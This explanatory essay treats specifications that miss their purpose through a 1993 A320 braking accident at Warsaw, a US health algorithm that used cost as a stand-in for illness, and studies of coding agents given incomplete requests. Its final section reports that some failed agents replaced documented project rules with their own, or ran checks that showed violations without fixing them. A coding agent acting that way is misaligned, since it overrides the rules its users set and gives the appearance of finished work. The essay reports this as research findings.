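*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) offers a more encouraging result, a folding pocket card designed to help company commanders run short discussions in the field, for example during a meal. The commander describes a situation and asks a "what if" question. His subordinates answer and explain their reasoning, and they discuss whether the answers fit his intent. In one non-combat scenario, the stated intent is "Mission first. People always", and a soldier returning from leave reports seeing a comrade's wife flirting with other men.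 The subordinates decide what to do, and then whether they would act differently if the husband were about to go on leave.

Orvis and colleagues tried the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team discussed a tactical and a social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely than before, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

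The researchers described no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice or from any long conversation with the leader. Some teams were made up of captains on a course, with one randomly chosen to play the company commander. A team that has served together for a year may gain less from an hour's discussion than people who barely know their leader's views. The participants took the second questionnaire straight after the discussion, and none of them had to act on an order whose plan had failed.

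## An aircraft braking system that met its specification

A control system can't reconsider its instructions when they no longer serve their purpose, as a captain ordered to hold a bridge can. Its designers therefore have to foresee the situations it will meet. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in conditions that its braking logic didn't handle. The systems that should have slowed the aircraft didn't activate for nine seconds after the right wheels touched the runway, and it ran off the far end. Investigators found that the aircraft had been in working order.

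### Nine seconds on the runway

Flight 2904 from Frankfurt carried 64 passengers and six crew. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing second by second from the flight recorders.

A cold front was crossing the airport as the aircraft arrived. Crews landing ahead of it had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift, so the pilots flew faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual advised. The tower last reported a wind of 25 km/h from 160 degrees, a headwind of about 9 knots on this runway. But the wind was changing direction, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots, above its limit of 10. Heavy rain had just started.

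The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds after the right wheels touched | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Recorder registers the left wheels |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
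| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of the runway |

An A320 has three means of slowing down after landing. *Spoilers* are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. *Thrust reversers* redirect air from the engines forwards. The wheels also have brakes. On this aircraft, each system worked only under certain conditions:

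| System | Condition |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | The shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears are compressed, with at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both struts are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both sides are turning faster than 80% of a speed that the brake computer calculates |

The report is inconsistent about the brakes, because elsewhere it describes them as working only once the wheels reached 72 knots. The pilot tried them soon after the right wheels touched down, found that they didn't work, and asked his colleague to help. The crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers.

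The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, so the two struts together had to carry roughly a fifth of its weight. At that speed, the wings were still supporting most of the weight. The spoilers would have shifted it to the wheels, but they couldn't rise until the struts carried enough weight or the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough. The left wheels may have been touching the runway lightly before the ninth second, but their strut hadn't compressed far enough to close its switch.

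The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) pointed out that judging how much a computer's behaviour mattered in an accident requires numbers. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate. Between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.92 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from its first contact, at 170 knots or 87.5 metres per second, it would have stopped in 87.5² / (2 × 1.92) ≈ 1,990 metres, about 40 metres before the end of the runway. This assumes that the brakes would have worked just as well at the higher speed. If they had not, the aircraft might still have run off the end, but much more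 slowly.

### What else went wrong

The Main Commission ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes, ahead of the aircraft's design. Lufthansa's manual gave a landing distance of 1,964 metres for this weight with a 10-knot tailwind, 6 millimetres of water on the runway and no reverse thrust. A crew landing at the normal speed and in the normal place under those conditions would have had more than 800 metres of runway to spare.

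The crew crossed the start of the runway too fast and too high. At 50 feet their speed was about 159 knots instead of the recommended 130. They kept the engines above idle until the aircraft was six feet from the ground, so it floated a long way before touching down. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the pilots talked about the changing wind but didn't act on it. They could have aborted the landing even after the right wheels touched. The captain at the controls was taking a check flight after 90 days without flying, and the commission thought the captain testing him had given him too much independence.

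Other people had made the accident more likely. The tower received its wind data late. Lufthansa's manual warned that excess speed could lengthen the landing roll by about 25%, but did not explain how to calculate the landing distance at the higher speed it recommended. Three of the four main tyres had worn treads, which made them more likely to *aquaplane*, or slide on a layer of water without gripping the runway. The embankment was missing from the published description of the airport. Without the embankment, the aircraft would have needed about another 310 metres beyond the runway to stop.

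Pilots also had an incomplete description of the braking system. The flight crew operating manual said the spoilers extend at "touch down" of the main landing gear, and a pilot who feels the right wheels hit may well think he has touched down. The commission concluded that this crew wrongly believed both sides were on the ground. In *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, Ladkin (1995) had to complete the manual's description to rewrite it in a formal notation.

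### Why the reversers had a lock

The designers wanted reverse thrust to be available on the runway and never in flight. On 26 May 1991, a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok. The pilots lost control and all 223 people on board died. Airbus had built the Warsaw aircraft the year before, and its lock was also meant to keep the reversers from opening in flight.

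Reversers that open in flight may kill everyone on board, whereas reversers that stay shut on the runway make the aircraft roll further, which the distances in the manual already allow for. A designer who can't be certain whether the aircraft is on the ground therefore has a good reason to keep the reversers locked.

That reasoning is sound for the reversers alone, because the spoilers and wheel brakes can make up for their absence. But at Warsaw, the same light, uneven touchdown delayed all three systems.

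### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an account of requirements in the 1990s that shows how a system can work exactly as specified and still fail. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates it with a lift. It involves three kinds of statement:

- The *requirement*, R, describes what people want to be true in the world. When someone presses a button, the lift should come to that floor.
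- The *specification*, S, describes what the machine must do, and mentions only things the machine can sense or control. A lift controller can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor in the shaft, but it has no direct access to the position of the lift.
- The *domain assumptions*, D, are claims about the world that have to be true if the machine's actions are to bring about the requirement.

In Jackson's lift example, a floor's sensor is on whenever the lift is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. When the motor switches off on the way up, the lift rises 8 inches before it halts. The specification can therefore require the controller to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on, and then switch it off. The lift will then be 8.25 inches below the floor, so it will stop 0.25 inches short, which is close enough for passengers to step out.

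Now suppose the brake wears and the lift rises 14 inches after the motor stops. It will stop almost six inches above the floor. The controller still meets its specification, so a programmer looking for a bug in it won't find one.

Engineers write the relationship as

D, S ⊢ R,

where ⊢ means that R can be proved from the statements on the left. (Jackson uses E, for environment, in place of D.) The proof may not rely on any other fact about the world. If it works only because the cable never slips, then "the cable never slips" is one of the domain assumptions, and someone should write it down and check it.

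Sometimes no specification can meet the customer's requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The controller can detect that someone pressed the button for the fifth floor, but it can't tell whether the person who got out at the third floor pressed it. The building would need different equipment, because better programming can't recover this information, just as the neighbour couldn't work out from the word "inside" whether to water the plants daily or weekly.

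A signal can also appear to measure one thing while measuring another. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators' indicator showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator measured whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve, so it was reliable only if the valve always responded to the current.

Jackson uses "specification" in a narrower sense than the one applied to treaties and medicine labels. His requirement (R) is also something a person has written down, so it may already omit part of the intent before anyone starts on the specification (S). Zave emphasises how little of this concerns the computer, writing that the environment "is the only thing" that matters for requirements.

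### The aircraft example

Jackson applied this account to the A320 in a 1995 book, using a simplified version of its logic. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, sets the example out in four lines:

- **R:** Reverse thrust is enabled when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and disabled at all other times.
- **S:** Reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
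- **D1:** The sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **D2:** The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The proof is valid and replaces one phrase at a time. By S, reverse thrust is enabled exactly when there are pulses. By D1, there are pulses exactly when the wheels are turning, and by D2, the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. So reverse thrust is enabled exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is R.

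But D2 is false. An aquaplaning aircraft moves along the runway while its wheels turn slowly or not at all. With no pulses, the machine follows S and keeps the reversers locked, although R requires them to be available.

D2 is an "if and only if" claim, so it can fail in either direction. When an aircraft aquaplanes, it moves along the runway without its wheels turning. After every take-off, the wheels keep turning for a while even though the aircraft is no longer on the runway. Under this simplified specification, a pilot could then open the reversers in the air.

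The real reversers depended on both struts being compressed, not on wheel rotation, so aquaplaning doesn't explain why they stayed shut. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* suggests that the accident may have resulted from the assumption about turning wheels, but for the reversers the false assumption was closer to "both struts carry at least 6.3 tonnes if and only if the aircraft is on the runway". A fast aircraft with one wing low can be on the runway without meeting that condition. Wheel speed did matter for the brakes, and the spoilers could be triggered by either wheel speed or strut compression. The Main Commission thought that the aircraft had probably aquaplaned from the start of its landing roll. Near the end of the runway, the wheels locked and slid on a cushion of steam, and the aircraft's deceleration was about 30% lower over the last 180 metres.

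The simplified version is therefore partly wrong about the physical cause but right about the kind of error. In both versions, the machine meets its specification, but the requirement fails because a claim about the world is false.

### What testing would have missed

A mathematical proof that the braking software satisfies S would not have prevented the accident, because S required the system to wait. The proof would cover the program and the computer it runs on, neither of which contains information about rain at Warsaw.

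Easterbrook divides an engineer's checks into *verification* and *validation*. Verification means checking that the program satisfies S, and that S would bring about R if D were true. A computer can in principle do both when the statements are precise enough. Validation means checking whether R is what people need and whether D is true, which requires knowledge of runways, tyres and weather. Some researchers now propose translating the requests people give coding agents into formal logic, which helps mainly with verification.

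Tests can miss this mistake if the simulator's programmers have also built in D2. For example, if the simulator calculates wheel speed from the aircraft's speed along the runway, the simulated wheels will turn on every landing, however hard it rains, and the simplified system could pass any number of tests.

Van Lamsweerde describes a more useful method called *obstacle analysis*. The engineer supposes that each assumption is false and looks for events that could make it false. He applies it to a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the engine speeds up. The design assumes that the engine speeds up only because the driver has pressed the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the handbrake could release while the driver is waiting on a hill. Knowing this, the engineer can change the condition or add a button.

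This method depends on somebody thinking of the air conditioning, and it produces far more obstacles than anyone can deal with. Easterbrook suggests that mice might get into the wheel compartments and use the wheels for exercise during the flight, which would break D2, as aquaplaning does. Engineers have to judge which obstacles are likely or dangerous enough to matter. A wet runway with a crosswind clearly qualifies, but at Warsaw the aircraft also had an illegal tailwind and was nearly 30 knots too fast.

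Jackson argues in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that most serious failures of computer-based systems are not caused by a program failing to meet its formal specification. The Warsaw accident fits that description, although a single accident can't show how common such failures are.

### Changing the condition

The Main Commission recommended that the operator's manual give corrected landing distances for faster approaches. It also asked Airbus to consider an emergency control that would let pilots use the spoilers and reversers even when the usual conditions were not met.

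Airbus reportedly lowered the load needed on each strut from 6.3 tonnes to 2 tonnes. This lets the systems start earlier after a gentle landing, but a bounce can also trigger them more easily. An aircraft that lands firmly and bounces may briefly compress both struts, and its spoilers could then be rising while it is a few metres above the runway.

Designers could instead have let the reversers open when either strut was compressed. This would have unlocked them almost at once at Warsaw, but a single faulty switch could then unlock them in flight. Suppose each switch wrongly shows a compressed strut on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Both would be wrong together on one flight in ten billion, while at least one would be wrong on about one flight in 50,000. The reversers would still open only if a pilot selected reverse, but the lock is there to keep them closed if a pilot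 does so in flight.

On later A320s, the spoilers rise by about 10 degrees if the pilot has selected reverse thrust and only one main strut is compressed. This reduces the wings' lift, so the other side settles onto the runway and its strut compresses, which helps make the domain assumption true. The reversers, which are more dangerous, still require both struts to be compressed. The Warsaw crew selected reverse four seconds after the right wheels touched, so this design might have started raising the spoilers about five seconds earlier, provided that the right strut was still compressed.

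An emergency control would replace the assumption about struts with an assumption that pilots know whether they are on the ground. The pilots at Warsaw were right that the aircraft had landed, but wrong to think that both sides were firmly down. Pilots can also make the opposite mistake. In 2002 a Luxair Fokker 50 crashed in bad weather while approaching Luxembourg, after the crew made errors and thrust was reversed in flight, and 20 of the 22 people on board died.

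## A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Airbus's engineers used the load on the landing gear as a sign that an aircraft was on the ground. Similarly, American health systems chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs, and took a high score as a sign of serious illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

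### How hospitals used the score

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, in which dedicated nurses coordinate treatment and patients get additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so a health system wants to give places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it is the difference between how a patient would do in the programme and how the same patient would do without it. Health systems assumed instead that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and developers then used future cost to represent need. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

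The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received background information and was asked to consider enrolling them.

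Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the 2013 to 2015 scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all of whom had insurance. The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, and compared the two groups at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

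Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. A check that ignored this difference would have missed the bias. The algorithm might even have seemed to favour Black patients, because they made up about 18% of the patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores and 12% of the whole sample.

The researchers simulated removing the gap to estimate how many places it affected. They swapped white patients above the threshold for Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

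The second figure came from swapping patients, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the result of changing the algorithm's target from cost to illness. The algorithms that the researchers retrained produced much smaller changes. The swaps also went in only one direction, so very sick white patients just below the threshold stayed out. A rule that picked the sickest patients of either race would have let some of them in.

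### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year, and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that checked the predictions against what it actually spent would have found little wrong.

Black and white patients could have the same costs but different health because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year on average. Comparing patients with the same specific conditions reduced the difference to $1,144, so the mix of illnesses explains only part of it. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

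Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost. People with insurance may still lack transport, childcare or time off work, and these problems affect Black patients more often because they are more likely to be poor. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. In a randomised trial the researchers cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The study doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

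An invented example shows how access to care can change a patient's rank. Anna and Beth have the same four chronic conditions and are equally ill. Anna lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave. In a year she has eight specialist visits ($3,200), takes all her medicines ($1,800) and has a planned operation ($6,000), for a total of $11,000. Beth can't easily leave work. She has two specialist visits ($800), takes half her medicines ($900) and goes to the emergency department once ($2,500), for a total of $4,200. Anna, Beth and two others, Carl and Dora, are candidates for two places in their hospital's programme.

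| Patient | Chronic conditions | Next year's cost | Rank by cost | Rank by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | $11,000 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Carl | 1 | $9,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Beth | 4 | $4,200 | 3 | Joint 1 |
| Dora | 3 | $3,500 | 4 | 3 |

If the algorithm predicts all four costs to the dollar, the places go to Anna and to Carl, whose only condition needs an expensive operation. Beth misses out because any accurate prediction of cost will rank her third, so more data or a better model can't help her.

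In Jackson and Zave's terms for requirements, the false domain assumption was that equally ill patients cost the same. An insurer setting next year's premiums wouldn't need that assumption, because it wants to know what patients will cost. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes these two uses and concludes that predicting a recorded quantity well doesn't show that the quantity represents what people meant to measure.

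### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The algorithms differed only in what they were trained to predict. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

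| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also accounted for about 40% more of the active chronic conditions, but less of the spending.

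A health system that mainly wants to save money might therefore prefer to keep predicting total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that this was reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to reduce costs. But they also report that such programmes don't lower costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. On that evidence, avoidable cost would be a better target even for a health system that cares only about money.

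Doctors could have corrected for the bias in the scores, because they decided whether to enrol many of the patients. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors made up for little of the algorithm's bias, even though they had information from patients' records.

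The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the same data, inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

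The teams planned to include an improved version in a later release, but the 2019 paper doesn't report that any hospital had adopted it. The researchers also offered free help with removing bias from other health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

### Diagnoses also depend on access

A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too, because a condition usually enters a patient's record only after a doctor has diagnosed it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave illnesses undiagnosed and therefore missing from medical data. Suppose Beth's doctors have found only two of her four conditions. If the hospital ranks patients by their number of recorded conditions, she ranks below Dora and misses out again.

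This objection weakens the remedy more than the finding. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8, and an algorithm that predicts recorded conditions will still overlook some of the sickest people. Laboratory results partly avoid the problem, because a test can show high blood sugar in someone with undiagnosed diabetes, but only if the patient gets the test. A simple count of conditions also ignores severity, so an underactive thyroid counts as much as heart failure.

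The assumption that the sickest patients benefit most may also be wrong. Someone with five well-controlled conditions may gain much less from a nurse's help than someone with one uncontrolled condition. A hospital could test this by allocating some places by lottery and comparing the patients who got one with those who didn't. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't run such a trial, so their results show which targets identify more illness but not which would do patients the most good.

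### How a team arrives at a target

Cost was convenient to use because insurers record it for every patient they cover, while health has no single precise measure. It was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

Researchers use the term *problem formulation* for turning a vague aim into something a model can predict. Passi and Barocas studied this process for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), spending six months inside a large American company where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads.

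The staff disagreed about what made a good lead, but settled on one that a dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team didn't have enough data. It turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of the leads, and only as ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the task became predicting who was above 500. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which includes scores on both sides of 500. The models did little better than chance in that range, and the company eventually halted the project.

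Each change made sense given the data the team had, but the final target could have led the company to treat customers very differently than under the matching plan. For example, the company could originally have sent someone with a credit score of 480 to a dealer who lends to such people, but under the later plan it would have dropped them. Passi and Barocas don't claim that matching was necessarily fairer, since it could have repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions. They found that the staff never explicitly discussed these ethical differences. By the end, a business analyst was blaming the failure on how hard it was to tell different kinds of low credit score apart, rather than how hard it was to define a good lead.

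One company can't show how common this is, but *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare. They mostly had to make do with existing data. They wanted a target that captured what they meant, but it also had to be simple, predictable, usable in other settings and affordable. When a candidate failed one of these criteria, they replaced it or combined several outcomes into one target. Medical cost does well on all of these criteria except capturing what was meant.

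Small changes in how a target is defined can change whom a model selects. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research on tax audits in which predicting how much tax people had misreported selected very different people from predicting whether the amount exceeded a threshold. Suppose one taxpayer has a 5% chance of having hidden $1 million, and another has a 90% chance of having hidden $10,000. A model that predicts the amount would rank the first taxpayer higher, because the expected amounts are $50,000 and $9,000, but a model that predicts whether someone hid more than $5,000 would rank the second higher.

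### Construct validity

Social scientists use the word *construct* for something, like medical need, that they can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) divides construct validity into seven aspects. It applies four of them (content, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity) to this kind of algorithm, and the same reasoning extends to the other three.

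| Aspect | Question | Future cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, because sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover what is relevant and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | Agreement with other cost-based scores proves little, since they share the flaw |
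| Discriminant validity | Does it accidentally capture something else? | Yes, it captures access to care, which is related to race |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that aren't part of the measure? | Unevenly, because patients with equal scores had unequal health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | Poorly, because Black patients were much sicker on average but had only slightly higher scores |
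| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Healthier white patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients |

The question about content validity could have exposed the problem before anyone built a model. Someone only had to ask why one patient's bills might be higher than another's, and researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs.

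Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal the problem because they compare the predictions with the same kind of data the developers trained on. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes an additional test in which an analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome, such as the person's race, and measures how badly the algorithm predicts each. The algorithm passes only if its error is reliably larger for the unacceptable outcome than for every acceptable one. In Coston's university admissions example, the algorithm passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race. A failure is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference.

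The health algorithm would probably have passed if the analyst had listed high cost as acceptable and race as unacceptable, because it predicted cost well and the average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile, close to the 50th for the average white patient. To catch the mistake, the analyst would have had to list cost as unacceptable and some measure of health as acceptable, which would occur only to someone who already suspected that cost was the wrong target.

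### Later research and regulation

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues have since tried to find bias in health data before developers build a model. Their 2025 paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, uses a metric based on learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it gets more training data.

Researchers have also applied construct validity to AI systems outside medicine. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that grade other models' output, where the grade is a proxy for quality. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that people who evaluate AI systems still pay limited attention to whether their tests measure what they are meant to.

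According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the health algorithm broke no regulator's rules. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued rules on "patient care decision support tools" that require the organisations they cover to identify and address possible discriminatory effects. *Beyond Ethics* (2025) reports that nobody in the United States had yet been fined for algorithmic bias.

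The effect of such rules depends on what a hospital checks. This algorithm would have looked fair to a hospital that compared predicted and actual costs by race. The hospital would have found the problem if it had compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

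## A written request to a coding agent

The hospital's records could have shown that cost was a poor measure of illness, but the health algorithm had no way to check them. A *coding agent* is a language model with tools that let it read a software project's files, change them and run the program, so it can sometimes discover that a request is incomplete or mistaken. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models discover such problems.

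### Charging a customer twice

The main example is an online checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", which makes sense if you assume a timed-out payment has failed. But the request logs show that in most of these cases the payment went through and only the response was lost. An agent that adds the module as requested will charge those customers twice.

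The user wanted each order to go through with exactly one charge, but the request mentions only the retry. In the terms used for the braking system (D, S ⊢ R), the request relies on a false domain assumption, that a timed-out payment hasn't happened. An agent that reads the logs before writing any code can discover that the assumption is false and have the module check for an existing charge before retrying.

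To find out how often real requests are incomplete, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' exchanges with coding agents. Users sent an average of 17 messages per session. Annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements during those sessions, and the annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of them before the user stated them.

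The 52% depends on everything in the session up to that point, including error messages and the results of the agent's own attempts, so an agent couldn't necessarily have worked out half of the missing requirements before starting. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, so the curse of knowledge may have inflated the figure.

### Sixty-four incomplete instructions

Liu and colleagues then built 64 tasks, 40 in programming and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that a computer can check, and an agent can discover all five from the project's code and records or by running experiments. Each task comes with a full instruction and a partial one written as if by someone who understands only part of the problem. The partial instruction covers at most two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. Some partial instructions also include a mistaken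 proposal, such as splitting database text at every comma when some values contain commas.

The models had one attempt with the full instruction and up to four with the partial one. After each failed attempt, a simulated user reported one consequence, such as a double charge, and sent a new instruction. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight strongest models met all five requirements.

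| Model | Full instruction | Partial, first attempt | Partial, after up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |

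On the first attempt, the eight models scored between 53 and 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the loss look larger. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, for example, met 69% of the individual requirements but completed only 28% of the tasks. Measured by individual requirements met, the models' scores fell by between 23 and 43 points. But a payment module that meets four out of five requirements may still be useless if the fifth is to charge people only once.

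The researchers also ran the models with orders to follow the instruction literally and infer nothing. Telling the models instead to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. The share of tasks completed rose less, by 1.5 to 19 points. The comparison probably exaggerates what a developer would gain from such advice, because developers don't normally forbid an agent to infer anything.

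After the first attempt, the models improved mainly by responding to complaints. When the simulated user reported a problem, the models met the requirement behind it on their next attempt 37% to 59% of the time. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone pointed out a problem. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, it ran a check that displayed the violation but never fixed it.

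Having the agent write a plan first didn't help. Of the three models tested this way, none completed more tasks and two completed fewer, often because they stopped exploring too early. Like the captain's backbrief, a plan can be perfectly consistent with a misunderstanding.

This is a preprint, and its tasks are artificial. An AI model drafted them, human experts checked and repaired the drafts, and another model played the user. The size of the drop depends partly on how much the researchers chose to leave out. They also made sure the project contained evidence for every missing requirement, which real projects often lack. The study tested no Claude or Gemini models.

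### Good guesses that don't last

An earlier study, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), measured what models do about missing requirements when they have no project to examine. Yang, Shi and colleagues looked at prompts that developers write for applications such as a travel adviser, where one set of instructions has to serve many customers. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt included half of the requirements for its job, and the researchers checked whether GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also met the other half.

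A model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. This share was highest for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about bad weather.

A model that starts every answer with a summary will meet an unstated requirement for one without inferring anything about the developer, though Yang and colleagues call these successes guesses. Default habits like this would also explain why the successes were fragile. When the researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, they found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim. A developer who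 had never written that requirement down probably wouldn't have been testing for it either.

Writing every requirement into the prompt made models miss more of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also missed ones that didn't. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for requirements they could safely leave out, which made prompts more than 40% shorter and improved accuracy by 3.8%. A prompt shortened this way suits one version of one model, so the developer has to retest it after every update.

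Newer models may cope better with long lists. The eight models in the 2026 study completed an average of 89% of the programming tasks when the instruction covered all five requirements, but five is far fewer than 19.

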